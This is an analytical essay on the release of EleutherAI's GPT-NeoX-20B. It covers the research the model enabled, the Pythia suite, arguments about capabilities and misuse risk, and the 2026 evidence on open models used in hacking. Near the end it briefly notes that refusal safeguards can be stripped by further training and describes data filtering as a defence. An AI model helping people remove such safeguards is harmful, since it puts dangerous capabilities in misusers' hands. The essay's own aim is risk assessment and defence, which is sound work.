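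The results do not support the idea that this research needed a model as large as GPT-NeoX-20B:

| Test (before → after the intervention) | GPT-J-6B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, no examples (% correct) | 5.5 → 57.5 | 6.7 → 57.1 | 8.2 → 83.8 |
| Function vector, shuffled examples (% correct) | 39.1 → 90.8 | 32.5 → 90.7 | 52.3 → 96.5 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits (overall score) | 22.4 → 85.8 | 23.7 → 82.0 | not tested |

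GPT-NeoX-20B did no better than the much smaller GPT-J-6B, which EleutherAI had released the year before. It was useful for checking that the methods still worked in a larger model, but by the time the three papers appeared, researchers could have used an even larger open model, such as OPT-66B or BLOOM.

GPT-NeoX-20B had the advantage of public training data. Belrose and colleagues preferred to fit the tuned lens on text that the developers had held out from training. They could take this text from the Pile for GPT-NeoX-20B, but they needed help from a member of the OPT team for Meta's OPT models. GPT-NeoX-20B also shared its data and most of its design with GPT-J-6B, which made the two convenient to compare.

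### The checkpoints and Pythia

EleutherAI had kept the training checkpoints so that other researchers could study them. About a year after the release, it admitted that it had received "zero serious requests" for them.

The offer was inconvenient because people had to ask for the files, and 150 checkpoints of 41 gigabytes each would take up about 6 terabytes. A single model also cannot show how learning depends on model size. Researchers could compare GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B, but the models differed in tokenizer, software and the order of their training data, so any difference in behaviour could have several causes. Biderman and colleagues later wrote that EleutherAI's earlier models "strictly speaking do not form a suite", although researchers often treated them as one.

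They designed Pythia to solve this problem. It consists of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, in two sets of eight. One set was trained on the Pile and the other on a version without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. Anyone can download 154 checkpoints of each model and reconstruct exactly what text it had been trained on at each checkpoint. According to EleutherAI, two papers cited Pythia within a week of its release in December 2022, and a dozen people wrote to express their enthusiasm.

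This allowed experiments that GPT-NeoX-20B did not. In one, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training from a saved checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers about gender and occupation. Because everything else stayed the same, the researchers could attribute the difference to the pronouns.

In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues measured how much more accurately models multiplied numbers that were common in the training data than numbers that were rare. When the models were given four examples, the gap grew from 7.8 percentage points early in training to 12.8 at the end in the 1-billion-parameter model, and from 12.6 to 66 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Size therefore mattered, in line with EleutherAI's claim that some properties appear only in large models, but the sharp increase appeared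 far below 20 billion parameters.

Pythia also took less compute than one might expect. Training one set of eight models took about 136,000 GPU-hours, while GPT-NeoX-20B took about 176,000 on the same type of chip. In total, Biderman and colleagues used four times the compute of one set, because they trained two sets and then repeated both with better settings. They reused the tokenizer and training software from GPT-NeoX-20B, so the larger model contributed to this research indirectly even though there was no demand for its checkpoints.

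### Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of the inner workings of language models still use open weights, mostly those of small models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) covers GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* includes GPT-J-6B alongside newer models. These are only examples, but they suggest that researchers still need open weights but no longer need EleutherAI to supply large models, because companies now publish plenty that are big enough for such work.

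EleutherAI expected lessons from these models to carry over to later systems, and that has proved partly right. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are still large language models, although developers now train them extensively with reinforcement learning and use them as agents. Black and colleagues had written that language models are "not well-described as coherent agents", so today's systems resemble the earlier models more in how they are built than in how they behave.

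Specific findings do not always transfer, even between ordinary language models. Function vectors worked in GPT-J-6B, GPT-NeoX-20B and Llama 2, but *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success so far in getting them to work on Gemma 3 with prompts that contain no examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies a second group of attention heads that represent tasks in the Llama model, and this group barely overlaps with the one that produces function vectors. The original method may therefore have captured only part of how models recognise a task.

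## The claim that release would add little risk

In both versions of the paper, Black and colleagues accept that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B could speed up capabilities research. In the February draft, they add that this would leave less time to solve the alignment problem. They still judge the risk acceptable.

### Why the authors expected little effect on capabilities

In the draft, Black and colleagues reason that the organisations pursuing capabilities research most aggressively had no use for a model that "significantly trails the state of the art". They also argue that the most valuable knowledge, that language models become more capable as developers scale them up, was already public. Once developers know this, implementation details matter little, as the number of groups that had built their own large models suggested.

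The argument about scaling goes back to EleutherAI's 2021 post *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, where the group argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done "the moment the paper was published". EleutherAI believed the GPT-3 paper had shown how simple such a model was to build, and that anyone with enough money could then build one. It cited OpenAI's estimate that it led imitators by about six months at best, and listed six large models from other well-funded developers.

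EleutherAI used the 99% to express confidence, since it did not define a unit of damage or calculate anything. The list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the six, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper. They show that large companies were already scaling up language models, but not that the paper prompted them to.

EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, made a narrower claim in a 2022 podcast interview, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. He compared training large models to alchemy and said that two years earlier only a few dozen people, all at large corporations, had really known how to do it. He estimated that perhaps a few hundred knew how in 2022, and said computing power was the biggest obstacle. Most groups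 therefore needed more than the knowledge that scaling works, but the leading laboratories already had the rest.

### Estimates of what publication sped up

Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2022 how much different kinds of publication had helped developers catch up with GPT-3. He gave a best guess and a 90% range for each effect, and said he was highly uncertain.

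| Information or model | Effect | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, published | Compute saved in replicating GPT-3 | 8% | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's training settings, published | Time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | Delay to Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
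| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, unavailable | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| OPT-175B and BLOOM, made widely available | Progress brought forward on downstream tasks | 0.5 months | 0–2 months |

Cottier found that open weights speed up progress on downstream tasks, the practical jobs people give a trained model, because more people can try out prompts and train the model further. But he thought they had probably done little to speed up the development of more advanced models. Open models of GPT-3's size arrived about two years after GPT-3, by which time Google and DeepMind had better ones. He was 90% confident that training code published after such a delay would bring forward the leading developers' future releases by no more than a month.

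This supports EleutherAI's expectation that the leading laboratories would gain little. GPT-NeoX-20B was too far from GPT-3 to meet Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model, so its effect on downstream tasks was probably smaller than that of OPT-175B and BLOOM.

His estimates fit less well with the idea that implementation hardly matters. His best guess is that the lack of GPT-3's code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but Meta by only two weeks. Withholding code and data seems to have slowed a small group of part-time volunteers much more than a large company. EleutherAI removed these obstacles for the next small group by publishing its own code and data.

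### What people built with it

A release can help the leading developers move faster, or it can let more developers follow them. In the April paper, Black and colleagues describe capabilities research as work that seeks to push the state of the art. Their claim holds up well under that definition, but the definition leaves out the second effect.

The best-known models built from GPT-NeoX-20B belong to that second kind. NovelAI trained it further on fiction to make Krake, which it offered to users of its writing tool in 2022. In March 2023 the company Together trained GPT-NeoX-20B on more than 40 million instructions and released the resulting chatbot as GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, a much stronger system, a little over three months earlier.

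Other developers reused the project's software and tokenizer but not its weights. Stability AI trained StableLM models with a version of EleutherAI's software. MosaicML adopted the tokenizer for MPT-7B, and the Allen Institute for AI used a modified version of it for OLMo. These open models trailed the best closed ones, so the release mainly helped more organisations build language models.

Microsoft and Nvidia drew heavily on the Pile, GPT-NeoX-20B's training data, for Megatron-Turing NLG. That model had 530 billion parameters and was the largest dense language model when they announced it in October 2021. Meta also used part of the Pile for OPT-175B. EleutherAI had published the Pile more than a year before GPT-NeoX-20B, so its use in these models does not refute a claim about GPT-NeoX-20B, but it does mean that EleutherAI's work as a whole contributed more to the frontier than GPT-NeoX-20B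 did.

In her 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Stella Biderman called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI and credited them with key improvements in training efficiency and model architecture. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument about capabilities, because giving such productive researchers better models should speed up capabilities research. Both claims could be true if most of their innovations came from work on small models and did not depend on having a 20-billion-parameter one, but Black and colleagues do not make that argument.

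### Misuse

In the April paper's brief argument about misuse, Black and colleagues find it curious that developers who warn against releasing language models keep using the models themselves. They argue that the companies and governments rich enough to train such models are "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm with them than "a random individual".

That comparison may be accurate, but it does not show that release adds little risk. Open weights are available to everyone at once, including organised criminals, and a small probability of harm per person can add up over many people. Releasing a model also does not stop companies and governments from misusing theirs. The argument shows only that withholding models leaves a large source of harm in place.

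In the 2021 post, EleutherAI made a better argument. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. Leahy gave the example of Russian disinformation, since a government can buy a supercomputer. EleutherAI also compared language models to Photoshop. People learned to deal with faked pictures without banning the software, and the group thought society would likewise do better to study machine-written propaganda than to hide the tools. But the first argument depends on the most dangerous actors also being well funded. It is much weaker for fraudsters than for states, because fraudsters may be unable to train a model but can easily download one.

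A more useful test is marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which Biderman co-wrote, sets out a way to assess it. An analyst identifies a specific threat, asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then looks for evidence that open models make it worse.

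Releasing GPT-NeoX-20B probably added little risk. In February 2022, someone who wanted to mass-produce spam or propaganda could already download GPT-J-6B or Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, pay for GPT-3, or hire people to write. GPT-NeoX-20B was only modestly better than the free alternatives and harder to run. According to the April paper, the cheapest suitable hardware was a pair of high-end gaming cards or one professional GPU, and further training required much more hardware. Meta also released a larger model within three months.

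Two well-known cases of misuse of EleutherAI's models are consistent with the claim that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B added little risk, because both involved GPT-J-6B. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J-6B on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and let the resulting bot post there thousands of times. WormGPT, a chatbot offered to criminals in 2023 for writing fraudulent emails, was reportedly also based on GPT-J-6B. Neither case counts against the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, but both show that people do misuse open models and that a small model can be good enough for the purpose. The known cases are a minimum, since readers of a spam message can rarely tell which model wrote it.

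GPT-NeoX-20B added so little risk partly because EleutherAI had already released GPT-J-6B. A weakness of basing policy on marginal risk is that a developer can make a series of releases that each add little risk and end up releasing a model it would never have released in one go.

### The objection from precedent

Leahy had once accepted an argument against releasing a model that was not itself very dangerous. In 2019, as a student, he built a replica of GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was withholding for fear of misuse. He planned to publish it, although it did worse than the original on many measures. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent. If one person released a replica of a withheld model, they argued, later developers would have less reason to be cautious, even with a truly dangerous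 model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November.

The same objection applies to GPT-NeoX-20B. Black and colleagues tried to limit the precedent by writing that their argument "hinges crucially" on the circumstances, and they urged others to think carefully about what, how and when they release. According to Leahy, EleutherAI also discovered at least two ways to improve capabilities before anyone else and did not publish them at first. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

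These conditions became less well known than the model. In the 2022 interview with the Open Source Initiative, Leahy complained that people thought EleutherAI believed everything should always be public. He said EleutherAI had never held this position, though several loosely associated groups did, and that he strongly disagreed with them.

It is harder to show that the release led others to publish large models. Meta had finished training OPT-175B by January 2022, and the collaboration behind BLOOM had begun work in 2021. Like EleutherAI, both projects justified their releases by saying that too few researchers had access to large models. Both would probably have released their models without GPT-NeoX-20B, though EleutherAI's earlier models may have made openness seem more normal.

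### Leahy and Biderman after the release

In spring 2022, Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment research company. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) deals with information that is dangerous to spread, such as findings that would bring artificial general intelligence sooner. The company decided to keep its models and findings private by default and make exceptions case by case. Leahy explained that much alignment work on existing kinds of models also makes them more capable. This is a problem for the argument in the February draft, which he co-wrote, because the release was meant to encourage that kind of work.

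Leahy did not disown the release, and Conjecture continued to defend it, arguing that access to weights would help alignment more than it would shorten the time available. In the podcast, Leahy said that EleutherAI had downstream effects that "may not have been a good idea", but that the optimists had "somewhat of an upper hand" on current language models. He likened these models to electricity, which people had once feared, and contrasted them with nuclear weapons. The same year, he acknowledged that releasing GPT-J-6B could have been a mistake, though he did not think it was.

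In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing it. In *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, an interview published by Ashby (2026), Leahy argued that superintelligence should be illegal worldwide and compared it to nuclear weapons. He had made the same distinction in 2022, so his campaign is not a retraction. But he had expected human-level AI to have much in common with the language models of 2022, which makes it harder to separate the AI he likened to electricity from the AI he likened to nuclear weapons.

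Biderman stayed at EleutherAI and continued to argue for openness. She told the senators that outside researchers were still relevant despite the enormous size of current models. In an account of EleutherAI, Phang, Biderman and colleagues say that the group's early members wanted to make sure the "dangers and pitfalls" of such models would not stay hidden from the public. On this view, openness is itself a safety measure. Companies have commercial reasons to play down the faults of their products, and outsiders can check the companies' statements only if they have comparable models to examine.

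EleutherAI's stated aims still include ensuring that the study of such models is not "restricted to a handful of companies", researching alignment and educating people about the risks. A ban on open weights would concentrate the technology and the knowledge of its dangers in the organisations that Black and colleagues considered most likely to do large-scale harm. However, the marginal-risk study that Biderman later co-wrote found considerable added risk from open image generators, which people use to make fake sexual images of others, but little from open models in automated searches for software flaws.

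Leahy and Biderman disagree less than their careers suggest. Both defended this release, and neither did so on the principle that everything should be open. They differ mainly over whether the more urgent danger is AI that nobody can control or AI controlled by very few.

### Whether the conditions hold in 2026

EleutherAI's argument depended on conditions that a later developer would have to check again. GPT-NeoX-20B came out 20 months after GPT-3 and was still weaker. EleutherAI also relied on the track record of models of GPT-3's size, reasoning in the 2021 post that they were "not world-endingly dangerous" because GPT-3 existed and no malicious AI had taken over. For the same reason, it said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size.

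The best open models of 2026 trail the best closed ones by only months, which leaves less time to learn what such systems can do. More importantly, trailing the frontier means only that a model offers little to the leading laboratories, not that it can do little harm. A model that is months behind in 2026 is far more capable than anything that existed in 2022.

Hacking is the clearest example. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot evidently thought the weights could add to the danger, and its precaution offset only a small part of the increase in score.

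There is also evidence that attackers use open models. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks using AI agents from September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

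This evidence on marginal risk is mixed. Some attackers gained access to models without downloading weights, so withholding open models would not have stopped them all. But the low cost of open models also adds risk, because it lets more people attack more targets. The 2024 finding that open models add little risk in cybersecurity may no longer hold.

EleutherAI has meanwhile worked on making open models safer before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including Biderman, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. Ordinary safeguards teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo them with a little more training. A model that never learned the information is harder to make dangerous this way. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on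 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Filtering has limits that matter for 2026 models. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an agent that can search for documents might find the information it lacks. Filtering is also likely to work better for specialised facts about pathogens than for hacking, which draws on the general programming skill that developers want their models to have. Moonshot's result is consistent with this difference.
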